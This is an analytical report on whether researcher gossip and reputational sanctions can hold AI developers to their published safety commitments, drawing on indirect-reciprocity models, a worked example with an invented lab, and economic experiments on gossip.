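# Can informal reputation networks hold AI developers to their safety claims?

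## What labs promise and how researchers' talk could enforce it

A few companies develop the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. People in the field call these companies labs, although they are large commercial businesses. Their models write software, do research and operate computers with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and a model might pursue goals its developers never intended. The labs acknowledge these dangers and tell the public what they are doing about them.

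A safety claim is any public statement by a lab about what it does or will do to keep its models safe. Many of these claims appear in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, which some labs call a model card, is released with a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. Labs also make safety claims in blog posts, interviews and pledges to governments.

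The law requires some of what labs promise. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers (those with the most advanced models) to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and that a European Union code of practice puts similar duties on its signatories. But these rules let companies write the substance of their frameworks and check their own compliance. Some practices also go beyond the legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to cover its legal duties and kept its older one as the foundation, including for those further practices. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release.

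Much of the scrutiny of AI labs is informal. Researchers inside and outside the labs watch what the companies do, compare it with what they promised, and tell one another. Nobody appointed these researchers, and they cannot fine a lab or forbid a release. Any influence they have over a lab comes from what others do after hearing them.

### Three kinds of safety claim

Safety claims can be descriptions of current practice, promises to publish something, or promises to sacrifice money or time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains all three. The company posted it on August 18, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and after early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

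OpenAI wrote that automatic detectors inspect the internal activity of its stronger models at every token (a word or piece of a word) whenever those models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Outsiders have almost no way to check this because the detectors run on OpenAI's machines, and only someone with access would know if a colleague had switched them off.

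OpenAI also promised a technical report on the incident "in the coming weeks". Anyone can notice if such a report fails to appear, though a thin report is harder to complain about than a missing one. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly promised to keep publishing its test findings with each frontier release.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence, from smaller runs, that its models behaved as intended. A lab that promises such a delay gives up time while its rivals keep going. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a more general promise not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. Such promises are common on paper. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier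 AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting deployment among the shared components.

These kinds of claims overlap. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a plain description of practice can also describe a large expense. Sorting the claims is still useful because the kinds differ in how a breach would come to light and how much a lab could gain from one.

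The wording of a promise also affects what critics can accuse a lab of. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will publish Risk Reports on its models, with some redactions. It calls the aims in its safety roadmap "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. A critic can therefore accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if a Risk Report never appears, but can only say that it fell short if it misses a roadmap goal.

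Even a firm promise can be hard to check. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, with no mechanism to monitor them and no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), 11 companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company might have kept the promise without saying so, and some silence about security is reasonable. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling (2025) had the same difficulty checking whether companies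 had kept the commitments in their frameworks. Stelling also calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score only 51%, though that is almost triple the median.

### Who talks, and where

Lab staff know the most, and they talk to colleagues, university co-authors, friends at other labs and people they meet at conferences. Some of what they say spreads. For instance, a commenter in a forum thread about *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounted private conversations in which Anthropic employees had said outsiders should hold the company to its policy. Former staff can speak more openly, at least in principle. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised one change on X and praised the update overall, and Fortune (2025) quoted both remarks.

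Academics and policy researchers usually work from published documents, as Wang and Stelling did, but some have closer ties to the labs. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, complained to Gioino about missing internal safeguards (*'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). Outside evaluators such as METR test models or review safety reports, sometimes with access that other outsiders lack. Among watchdog groups, the Midas Project, which published Gallagher's article, maintains a dashboard of changes to lab policies and alleged violations of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses the companies side by side and judges that their frameworks "have weak teeth".

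Other people read the labs' documents closely and write about them. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* analyzes a single lab policy in detail for newsletter subscribers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* covers the same policy for a more institutional audience and cautions that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Journalists repeat remarks from all of these people to readers who have never opened a system card.

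### Gossip, reputation and sanctions

Social scientists call much of this talk gossip. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, define gossip as communication between a sender and a receiver about a target who is absent or unaware of what they say. It need not be malicious or false. Over ten days, 309 Dutch adults reported 5,284 instances of gossip from their conversations, of which about 36% were negative, 33% positive and the rest neutral. A remark about a lab between two researchers over lunch fits the definition exactly, while a public scorecard fits it loosely because the lab can read it and respond.

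Gossip contributes to reputation, which is what others believe about an actor's past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. *Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016) defines a company's reputation as the beliefs about its quality held by stakeholders such as customers, investors and employees. Stakeholders cannot observe a company's intentions directly, so they use its past actions to predict its future ones.

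Indirect reciprocity is the usual explanation for why an actor would behave well for the sake of people it has never dealt with. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, states the rule as "I help those who have helped others". Suppose a lab gives a university group honest access to its test results, and a researcher elsewhere hears about it and agrees to work with the lab. The lab's openness has been rewarded by someone who never benefited from it. The same mechanism works against the lab if it misleads the university group and the researcher stays away. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) observe in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* that formal models of this process mostly assume that information about past conduct is public and honest, which is an optimistic assumption about labs.

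A reputational sanction is a loss that follows from a bad reputation, such as refused job offers, lost customers or withdrawn endorsements. Shapira distinguishes it from shaming. Angry posts about a lab are shaming, and they become a reputational sanction only when someone who would have worked for the lab, bought from it or invested in it decides not to. Shapira also restricts the idea to large, loose-knit markets, where people learn about companies through intermediaries such as the press. AI is hard to classify this way because many researchers know each other, as members of a small profession do, but most of a lab's customers and investors are outside that circle.

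### Five steps from conduct to loss

For talk to discipline a lab, five things have to happen:

1. Someone observes the lab's conduct.
2. That person reports it to others.
3. The listeners come to agree that the lab broke its word.
4. They impose a loss on the lab.
5. The loss exceeds what the lab gained.

Shapira later divided reputational sanctioning in a similar way, into the revelation, diffusion, certification and attribution of information. The five steps also separate seeing a lab's conduct from telling others about it, because the people best placed to see it work for the lab. They add a comparison between the lab's loss and what it gains by breaking its promise, because even a painful loss may not change its conduct if the gain is larger.

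Reporting can stall because people choose whom they tell. In the Dutch diaries, participants valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with at 71 out of 100, and with the target at 47.5. Dores Cruz and colleagues read this as a way of avoiding retaliation, but it may also mean that a story circulates among friends and never reaches anyone who could act on it.

Agreement is hard to reach because listeners have to believe a report and then interpret it the same way. The evidence on how they decide what to believe is mixed. Hess and Hagen, discussed in the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, found that people give more credit to gossip from several independent sources. Dores Cruz and colleagues found no such effect in daily life, perhaps because their participants believed nearly everything they heard. On interpretation, Shapira argues that stakeholders punish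 a company lightly for what they see as an isolated mistake and heavily for what they see as a deep flaw, because only the flaw matters for their own future dealings with it. Giardini and colleagues point out that in a tightly clustered network, the same actor can have different reputations in different clusters. A lab's own staff and the regulars of a critical forum could therefore hear the same facts and draw opposite conclusions.

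An invented example shows how the steps combine. A lab called Tarn has promised that an outside team will test every new model for hacking ability before release. The test takes six weeks. A rival is about to launch, and Tarn's managers estimate that releasing six weeks earlier is worth $40 million. If the skipped test came to light and people acted on it, Tarn would lose $200 million in recruits, contracts and investment. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone who cares about the promise notices, a 50% chance that this person tells others, a 50% chance that the listeners then agree, and a 50% chance that they act. The chance of all four happening, and so of the loss, is 10%. On average, then, skipping the test costs Tarn $20 million and earns it $40 million, so a lab that cared only about money would skip it.

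In general, such a lab keeps its word when the chance of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss is greater than the gain. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the gain at $40 million.

| Change to the example | Chance of a loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $20 million |
| Someone is certain to notice | 12.5% | $25 million |
| Whoever notices is certain to report it | 20% | $40 million |
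| Nobody ever reports it | 0% | $0 |
| The possible loss doubles to $400 million | 10% | $40 million |

The chances multiply, so improving a step that already works well achieves little, and if any step fails completely, the size of the threatened loss doesn't matter. Even the two best rows only bring Tarn to indifference.

False accusations weaken the deterrent further. If researchers would wrongly punish Tarn 4% of the time when it ran the test, keeping the promise would lower its chance of a loss from 10% to 4%. That reduction is worth $12 million on average, compared with $20 million if there were no false accusations.

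Real managers have to guess these numbers, and some would keep a promise at a loss because they think the test matters. The effect of gossip is also hard to study, because if managers expect to lose by skipping the test and therefore run it, there is no breach to talk about. Silence around a lab can mean that the threat of gossip worked or that nobody was looking.

### What researchers can withhold, and whom they can tell

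Researchers can impose some losses on a lab themselves. The simplest way is to turn down a job there, and the next simplest is to resign. Both deprive the lab of a person's work, and resigning may also put someone who knows what happened in a better position to describe it.

People who never worked for a lab can refuse to write papers with its staff, probe its models for weaknesses or review its safety reports. They can also decline to vouch for its framework or take back earlier praise. Labs have said they want some of this outside help. Anthropic's policy, for example, calls for expert, credible, candid and disinterested outside reviewers for some of its Risk Reports, and its own employees cannot supply that credibility.

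Other losses depend on people with more money or power, whom researchers can inform. Researchers can go to the press, as the Midas Project did with a complaint that OpenAI had not published certain risk assessments. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Researchers can also warn customers, who may buy less, or investors, who may demand a higher return.

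They can also tell legislators, who can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and regulators, who can enforce existing duties. The fines may be small compared with what a company gains by breaking the rules. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 as $1 million per violation, a fortieth of what Tarn made by skipping its test. But an official inquiry can hurt a company more than the fine. Shapira argues that investigations and lawsuits reveal what managers knew and when, and that customers, investors and employees then use those facts to reassess the company.

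## Evolutionary models of reputation, disagreement and noise

In the Tarn example, we took the chance of punishment as given. Researchers use evolutionary game theory to study where that chance comes from. Checking a stranger's record and acting on it takes effort that others can skip, so it isn't obvious that the habit would survive. The researchers model artificial populations whose members follow simple rules, earn payoffs and copy the rules that have earned the most. Most of the models use the same small game.

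### The donation game and image scoring

In the donation game, one player (the donor) can give up an amount c to give another player (the recipient) a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. A donor who plays only once does better by refusing. But players meet many partners, sometimes as donor and sometimes as recipient, and later donors may be more generous to a player who has helped.

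In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave each player a public image score that rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Players helped only recipients whose score met their own threshold. In one simulation, each generation had 100 players and 125 random pairings, and help added ten times as much to the recipient's payoff as it took from the helper's. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. By generation 166, every player helped anyone with a score of zero or more. Players had two or three interactions each and almost never met the same partner twice, so they could not have been trading favours.

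Cooperation in the model became less secure when offspring occasionally adopted a random strategy. Players who help everyone do as well as careful players when nobody is exploiting them, so their numbers can rise by chance. Defectors, who never help, then return and exploit them until careful players take over again. If something similar happens among AI researchers, a long run of kept promises could make people less inclined to check the next one.

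Nowak and Sigmund also worked out how well informed the players have to be. In a simplified version, a player counts as good or bad depending on their last act as donor. A discriminator is a player who helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and knows any given partner's standing with probability q. Strangers get the benefit of the doubt. Refusing to help saves a donor c. It costs that donor b the next time they need help, but only if the next donor knows about the refusal. Discriminators can therefore hold out against defectors only if q × b is greater than c, or

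q > c/b

There must also be enough rounds for the loss to occur. When b is ten times c, an average of about 1.2 rounds per generation is enough if discriminators know everyone's standing, but more than five are needed if they know the standing of only 15% of players.

Tarn faced the same inequality. Its c/b was 20% ($40 million divided by $200 million), and the chance of a loss was only 10%.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated groups in which only about ten randomly chosen players saw each act. Over many generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The number of witnesses stayed the same as the groups grew, so each player knew about a smaller share of the others.

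### Judging an act by its target

Image scoring penalises people who refuse to work with a lab, even when their refusal is justified. Suppose Ana, an invented academic, declines to review Tarn's next safety report because Tarn misled its last reviewers. An observer who counts only help and refusals will mark Ana down as if she had refused an honest lab. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) states that image scoring cannot distinguish punishing a bad recipient from exploiting a good one. So Ana best protects her reputation by reviewing the report anyway, in which case Tarn loses nothing. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found image scoring also cannot stabilise cooperation once players sometimes mean to help but fail.

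The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation when judging an act. The table gives the verdict on a donor under four well-known rules.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
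| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

If everyone agrees that Tarn is bad, Ana keeps her good name under Simple Standing whatever she does. Under Stern Judging, she has to refuse Tarn to keep it. Under Shunning, she loses it after any encounter with Tarn, even if she refuses.

In the 2000s, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation, including rules that also consider the donor's own past reputation. They found eight, now known as the leading eight, which include Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, summarise what the eight have in common. Good players help each other and stay good. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad. A good player can refuse to help a bad recipient and stay good, which theorists call justified punishment. A bad player can become good again by helping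 a good one.

The eight rules differ in how they judge three cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight combinations. When errors are very rare, all eight rules keep nearly everyone cooperating and resist invaders as long as b exceeds c by any amount.

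Being able to recover a good reputation matters for labs too, since a lab that never can has less reason to keep its next promise. But forgiving rules are harder to sustain. Murase and Hilbe extended the theory to a wider family of rules and found that those which correct errors quickly need a larger benefit from cooperation to remain stable.

### When people form their own opinions

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority announcing each new reputation, which the whole population then adopts. AI has no such authority. Under private assessment, each observer forms an opinion separately. Two observers may see different events, or one may misread an event that both saw, and they then interpret the player's next action differently.

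Suppose instead that only Ana believes Tarn misled its reviewers, and she refuses to review the new report. Her colleagues think well of Tarn, so they think less of her for refusing. If one of them then declines to write a paper with her, the others will think that refusal justified, but a friend who still trusts Ana will not. The disagreement about Tarn has then led to disagreements about Ana and about the colleague who turned her down.

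*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the leading eight rules survive these conditions. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) reprints the study with its detailed results. The simulated population had 90 players: 30 who followed one of the leading eight, 30 who always helped and 30 who never did. Each player saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of them. After two million interactions, players using Stern Judging assigned reputations more or less at random, and players using a related rule called Judging thought everyone was bad. Players using any of the other six rules could still tell conditional cooperators from defectors.

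The researchers then let the strategies compete in populations of 50, with b/c set to 5. Defectors predominated against four of the eight rules, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging. The Judging rule survived alongside defectors, but nobody cooperated. Two more rules kept a moderate share of the population. Only Consistent Standing, which resembles Stern Judging but is more forgiving when a bad player helps another bad player, became the usual outcome. Even where one of the leading eight survived, players typically cooperated less than 70% of the time.

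A separate analysis started with a single disagreement and allowed no further errors. Under four of the rules, a large enough population usually recovered without any refusals to help. Under Stern Judging and Judging, the disagreement led on average to one more refusal. In a population that keeps making mistakes, such refusals keep occurring.

Schmid tried two ways to fix the leading eight. Making players more generous, so that they sometimes helped a bad recipient or overlooked a bad act, did not work, but replacing the two labels with a score did. Players kept a running tally for each person and treated anyone with a high enough tally as good, so one misread act was less likely to change their judgment.

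Disagreement does more harm than this list of failures suggests. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, proved that if people's opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative rule of this kind is evolutionarily stable. Ana wants Charlie to think well of her, and Charlie will judge how she treats Bob. If she can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, acting on her own opinion can't improve her standing with Charlie. She does best by helping either everybody or nobody, depending on how much a good reputation is worth. She then has no incentive to refuse help only to people she thinks badly of, so the threat that deterred defection disappears.

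Watching the same events does not necessarily solve this. Murase and Hilbe also modeled a population whose members all saw every act but judged it separately, with an error rate of 2%. Under Simple Standing, when one player thought well of someone, another agreed about 98% of the time. Under Stern Judging, agreement fell to 50%, no better than chance, and cooperation was unstable however large its benefit. A community that reads every system card could still disagree about them if its members are quick to condemn one another for dealing with the wrong lab.

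### How gossip restores agreement

Earlier theorists often assumed that gossip would bring opinions together, without modelling how. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, supplied the missing mechanism. Their model runs through four steps:

1. Every player meets every other player, once as donor and once as recipient.
2. Each player privately judges each donor from one randomly chosen interaction, with a small chance of getting it wrong. Two players may therefore judge the same donor on different acts.
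3. The players gossip about each donor.
4. After many repetitions reputations settle, and players begin to copy the strategies that pay best.

Gossip can take two forms. In each round of peer-to-peer gossip, every player adopts a randomly chosen peer's opinion of the donor. In gossip from a common source, one randomly chosen player is the source, and every other player adopts the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own.

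Peer gossip multiplies the amount of disagreement by e^(−τ), where τ is the number of rounds divided by the size of the group. A common source multiplies it by 1 − Q², because gossip guarantees that two people agree only if both of them consulted the source. The two forms have the same effect when

τ = −ln(1 − Q²)

A duration of 1, for example, reduces disagreement as much as an 80% chance of consulting the source does. So, in this model, a newsletter that most researchers read can reduce disagreement as much as many conversations.

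Neither form adds evidence. If 60% of the group thinks Tarn is honest before the talk begins, on average 60% will think so afterwards, but any two people are less likely to disagree. This agreement still changes how players behave, because someone who refuses to help a recipient they consider bad can expect observers to share that opinion and accept the refusal.

Kawakatsu and colleagues focused on Stern Judging. Without gossip, defection always took over. With b/c at 5 and a gossip duration of 0.4, a population of discriminators could sustain itself. But defection also remained stable, and a population that began with too few discriminators still ended up defecting, so gossip could protect an existing habit of holding people to account more easily than it could create one.

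When listeners sometimes flipped a verdict by accident as they retold it, the population had to gossip for longer. With enough of these errors, even endless gossip required a larger benefit than before.

The effects of bias were less predictable. When errors were rare, a bias towards praise reduced the amount of gossip needed and a bias towards criticism increased it. When errors were common, a slight bias towards criticism still increased the amount needed, but under Stern Judging a strong one reduced it, and could bring it below the amount needed with perfectly accurate gossip. This is because a strong bias in either direction pushes everyone towards the same opinion. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, more negative gossip always made cooperation harder to protect from defectors.

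The result on bias is hard to apply to labs. Players in the model benefit from agreeing about reputations, but someone deciding whether to trust a lab with a dangerous AI model also needs the judgment to be right. Kawakatsu and colleagues also gave every player the same bias. A lab's staff and its critics may have opposite biases about it, a case they leave to future research.

### How much gossip is enough

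Murase and Hilbe simplified the threshold by leaving out accidental refusals. Write r for b/c and ε for the assessment error, the chance that an observer judges an act wrongly. Stern Judging, also known as L6, can then sustain cooperation only if gossip lasts longer than

critical τ = ln{ [2 − r/(r − 1/(2(1 − ε)))] × [r/(r − 1/(1 − 2ε))] }

With r = 5 and ε = 0.02, the first bracket is 2 − 5/4.490 = 0.886 and the second is 5/3.958 = 1.263. Their product is 1.120, and its natural logarithm is 0.113. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller benefit and a larger error, with each result converted into rounds of talk and the equivalent chance of consulting a common source.

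| b/c | Assessment error | Critical duration | Rounds of talk in a group of 100 | Chance of consulting a common source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 11 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.316 | 32 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.154 | 15 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 50 | 63% |

The duration is the number of rounds in which people exchange opinions before they next look at the evidence themselves, divided by the size of the group. In each round, everyone adopts somebody's opinion of the same target. A duration of 0.113 means about 11 rounds in a group of 100 and about 113 in a group of 1,000, while the 33% chance of consulting a common source is the same for both groups. Large communities would therefore find it much easier to reach agreement through something many people read than through conversation. But the source in this model is an ordinary player with no special knowledge, and everyone who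 consults it picks up its mistakes.

Reducing b/c from 5 to 2 raises the threshold far more than a fivefold increase in error does. To see why, suppose Ana thinks well of a lab and helps it. Under Stern Judging, an observer who shares her opinion will approve, but one who thinks the lab is bad will hold the help against her. Murase and Hilbe's conditions imply that helping pays only if the chance that an observer shares her good opinion is greater than

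1/2 + c/(2b(1 − 2ε))

With an error of 0.02, this is 60% when b/c is 5 and 76% when b/c is 2. With an error of 0.10, it is about 63% and 81%, respectively. A good reputation is worth less when b/c is lower, so people can accept less uncertainty about how others will see them.

Even past the threshold, not everyone cooperates. At b/c = 5 and an error of 0.02, the model's equations give a cooperation rate of 56% at the critical duration and 94% at a duration of 1.

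Gossip also cannot make up for very poor judgement. However long people talk, b/c has to exceed 1/(1 − 2ε). The ratio has to be only slightly above 1 if observers are wrong 2% of the time, but above 5 if they are wrong 40% of the time. At that error rate, Tarn's ratio of exactly 5 would fail even in a community that agreed about everything. Outsiders judging a lab's internal safeguards from a few published pages might well be wrong that often.

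### Talkers with motives of their own

In the models so far, speakers make mistakes or share a bias, but none lies for gain. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* separates such lies from two other sources of misinformation, missing an event and hearing a speaker's honest mistake. Ohtsuki and colleagues had earlier found that enough rounds of talk make gossip robust to honest mistakes. Deliberate deception is more dangerous because the errors all serve the speaker's interests, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

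Kawakatsu and colleagues mention other models in which dishonest gossipers sometimes do better than honest ones, even though their lies tend to undermine cooperation. A community could therefore gradually lose its honest speakers without anyone intending it.

Whether a speaker gains from telling the truth depends on how closely the speaker's fortunes are tied to those of the listener and the target. The speaker gains from honesty if the truth helps people whose success benefits the speaker and hurts people whose failure does, and gains from lying if the truth does the opposite. When the truth has mixed effects, the speaker has to weigh them.

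Suppose an engineer at Tarn knows about the skipped test, and a close friend is thinking of joining the company. The truth would help the friend but could reduce the value of the engineer's shares. An engineer at a rival lab has no such conflict when the story is true, but would also gain by spreading a false one. Listeners who know where a speaker works can partly allow for this, though they may also dismiss an accurate warning because it came from a competitor.

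Even honest speakers need to mean the same thing by "good" and "bad". The labels have no meaning of their own in these models. Murase and Hilbe's earlier paper treats them as interchangeable, so a population that called its helpers "bad" would work equally well if everyone did the same. Most models supply the convention in advance. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among self-interested language-model agents, criticises the classic work for relying on static norms and often assuming centralised monitoring. Agents with neither must settle on how to judge one another before their gossip can be of much use.

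The same difficulty arises with safety claims. If Anthropic missed one of its roadmap goals, some researchers might call it a broken promise and others an honest report of slow progress, even if they agreed on the facts.

### Applying the models to labs

The models describe large populations of equals who meet at random and take turns at giving and receiving. AI has only a few leading labs, which makes their reputations easier to track. Nowak and Sigmund's larger groups struggled because ten witnesses per act were too few to keep track of everyone, whereas many researchers, journalists and watchdog groups follow the same few companies. But having so few labs also makes it harder to refuse to work with them. In the models, a player who turns down a bad partner soon meets another, while a researcher who won't work with the largest labs may have to give up a whole line of research.

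The people who judge labs also differ from the judges in the models, who are players themselves and worry about their own standing. A customer who drops Tarn doesn't need the approval of Tarn's other customers. If customers disagree about the skipped test, fewer of them leave, but they don't start condemning one another. For them, q > c/b is probably the better guide. Researchers rely on one another for jobs, references and co-authors, so their colleagues may judge them for refusing to work with a lab, and the results on private opinions apply more closely to them. Even so, the critical durations show only the direction of each factor's effect, because nobody has measured b/c or assessment error in this community.

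Labs can also choose what other people see, whereas in the models each observer catches or misses an act at random. Suppose Tarn makes ten promises and outsiders can check nine. That is 90% of its promises, far above the 20% that Tarn's costs require. But if Tarn breaks only the tenth, the relevant q is zero. Tarn also has good reason to keep the other nine, since a good record on those makes people less suspicious about the one they can't check.

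The donor in these games either helps or refuses, but a lab can partly keep a commitment, for example by cutting a six-week test to two weeks or publishing a thin report on time. Schmid's success with running scores suggests that graded judgements could make a reputation network more robust. Critics who keep a tally can respond to a pattern without treating every late document as a betrayal. They still have to agree roughly on how low a score can fall before they stop working with a lab, or they will again disagree about which labs are in good standing.

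How much a lab cares about its future also matters. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that when players can nearly always see one another's reputations, all the leading eight are stable if the weight players give to future payoffs exceeds c/b. For Tarn that threshold would be 20%, which an established company might easily exceed. A lab that expects the race for the best model to be decided within a year might not, because the recruits and contracts it would lose later would matter little to it compared with a launch next month.

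These models differ most from AI development in whether the people affected know what happened. In the donation game, the recipient always knows whether the donor helped, so every refusal has at least one witness with a reason to complain. When a lab skips a safety test, most of the people it puts at risk have never heard of the test.

The benefit b in the game is also both what help is worth to the recipient and what a donor with a bad name later goes without. For labs, these two amounts differ. Suppose that skipping the test exposes the public to an expected harm of $2 billion. Tarn still stands to lose only $200 million in recruits, contracts and investment. The benefit to the public from running the test is 50 times its cost, but Tarn's decision depends on the ratio of its own potential loss to that cost, which is 5 and would stay at 5 if the public harm were ten times as large.

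## Experiments on whether gossip works and how it misleads

Simulated players follow the rules their designers give them, but real people may ignore gossip, embellish it or believe it too easily. Psychologists and economists have therefore had volunteers play similar games for small sums of money.

Some of these experiments compare gossip with having no information about how a stranger has behaved, and others compare it with seeing the stranger's record directly. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, point out that most studies make the first comparison. A good result in such a study might come from gossip in particular, or from having any information about reputations at all. Both comparisons matter for AI labs, because outsiders have little besides gossip to tell them whether a lab's internal monitoring works, but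 they can read its system card for themselves.

### Gossip compared with silence

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) used a public goods game in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*. Four players each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among them. Each point contributed earned the group two points but returned only half a point to the person who gave it, so a selfish player would give nothing.

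The 216 participants each played three versions of the game for six rounds, with new partners every round. In every version, players saw what their current partners had given. In the gossip version, they could also send a note about one partner to the people that partner would meet next. In the exclusion version, readers of the notes could then vote to exclude a player, and two votes kept that player out of the next round.

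| Version | Average first contribution, out of 10 | Average total, out of 60 | Trend over six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 4.9 | 17.5 | Down |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Down |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Up |

The differences appeared in the first round, before anyone had sent a note, so the prospect of gossip was enough to change behaviour. But gossip on its own only slowed the decline in contributions. Contributions held up when players who read the notes could also refuse to play with someone, even though Feinberg and colleagues counted excluded players as giving nothing. Players who had been excluded for a round later contributed about as much as everyone else.

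People in the gossip version also used 85% of their chances to send a note, mostly about partners who had given less than the group's average. But sending a note cost nothing, and the target could not find out who had written it.

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, asked whether gossip works better than fines. They recruited 265 people online for a four-round public goods game. Some could send notes to a partner's future partners, some could give up points to take points from a partner, some could do both, and some neither. Each point given up took three from the partner.

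Players contributed an average of 7.4 points a round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they could not. The evidence for this difference is borderline, because if gossip had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5.1% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The effect on earnings was much clearer, with players who could gossip earning 64 points in total and those who could not earning 56. The option to punish lowered earnings from 65 to 55 and had no reliable overall effect on contributions, though it seemed to help in the last two rounds. Part of this contrast comes from the rules, because gossip was free and punishment destroyed points.

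The players then played a trust game, in which nobody could gossip or punish. An investor sent some money to another player, the experimenter tripled it, and the recipient decided how much to return. People who had earlier been able to gossip sent more (7.9 points against 6.4) and returned more (40% of what they received against 32%). Their better behaviour lasted for at least two rounds after the threat of gossip was removed.

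A later experiment by much the same team makes that result look less secure. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2019), in *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, put 240 students into groups of three. Person A divided 100 units of money with Person B, then played a trust game with Person C. In half the groups, C first saw B's ratings of how generous and trustworthy A had been. A gave B an average of 53 units when B could gossip and 43 when B could not. But only 80 people played Person A, and the researchers did not assign groups to the two conditions at random.

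In some groups, B could also reject A's offer, which left both with nothing. When A faced both gossip and possible rejection, A returned 23% of the money that C later sent. When A faced gossip but B had to accept any offer, A returned 39%. Without gossip, A returned 33% whether or not B could reject the offer. Wu and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people who give generously to avoid rejection can use the good name they earn to exploit the next person. Tarn, the invented lab, would do something similar if it kept its nine checkable promises and broke the tenth.

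Gossip also requires someone to watch, and being watched may itself change behaviour. In *Gossip and the Efficiency of Interactions*, Fehr and Sutter (2016) tried to separate the effects of gossip and of being watched with 528 students, who played ten rounds of a trust game. In the main treatment, a third player saw what share of the money a recipient had returned and could write to that recipient's next investor. Sending the message cost money. The writer named the most they would pay, and the message went through only if that amount was at least as high as a price the computer drew at random.

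Only about a quarter of the messages got through. Even so, the players' combined earnings were 28% higher than in a game with no third party, and recipients returned more money before any gossip could have reached an investor. In another treatment, the third player could watch but not write. The draft concluded that observation could not explain the gains from gossip, but the published version, *Gossip and the efficiency of interactions* (Fehr and Sutter, 2019), attributes a large part of the increase to observation alone. The later conclusion should take precedence. In experiments without a watch-only treatment, some of the effect credited to gossip may therefore come from being watched. If labs respond in the same way, admitting an outside evaluator could improve their conduct even if the evaluator publishes nothing.

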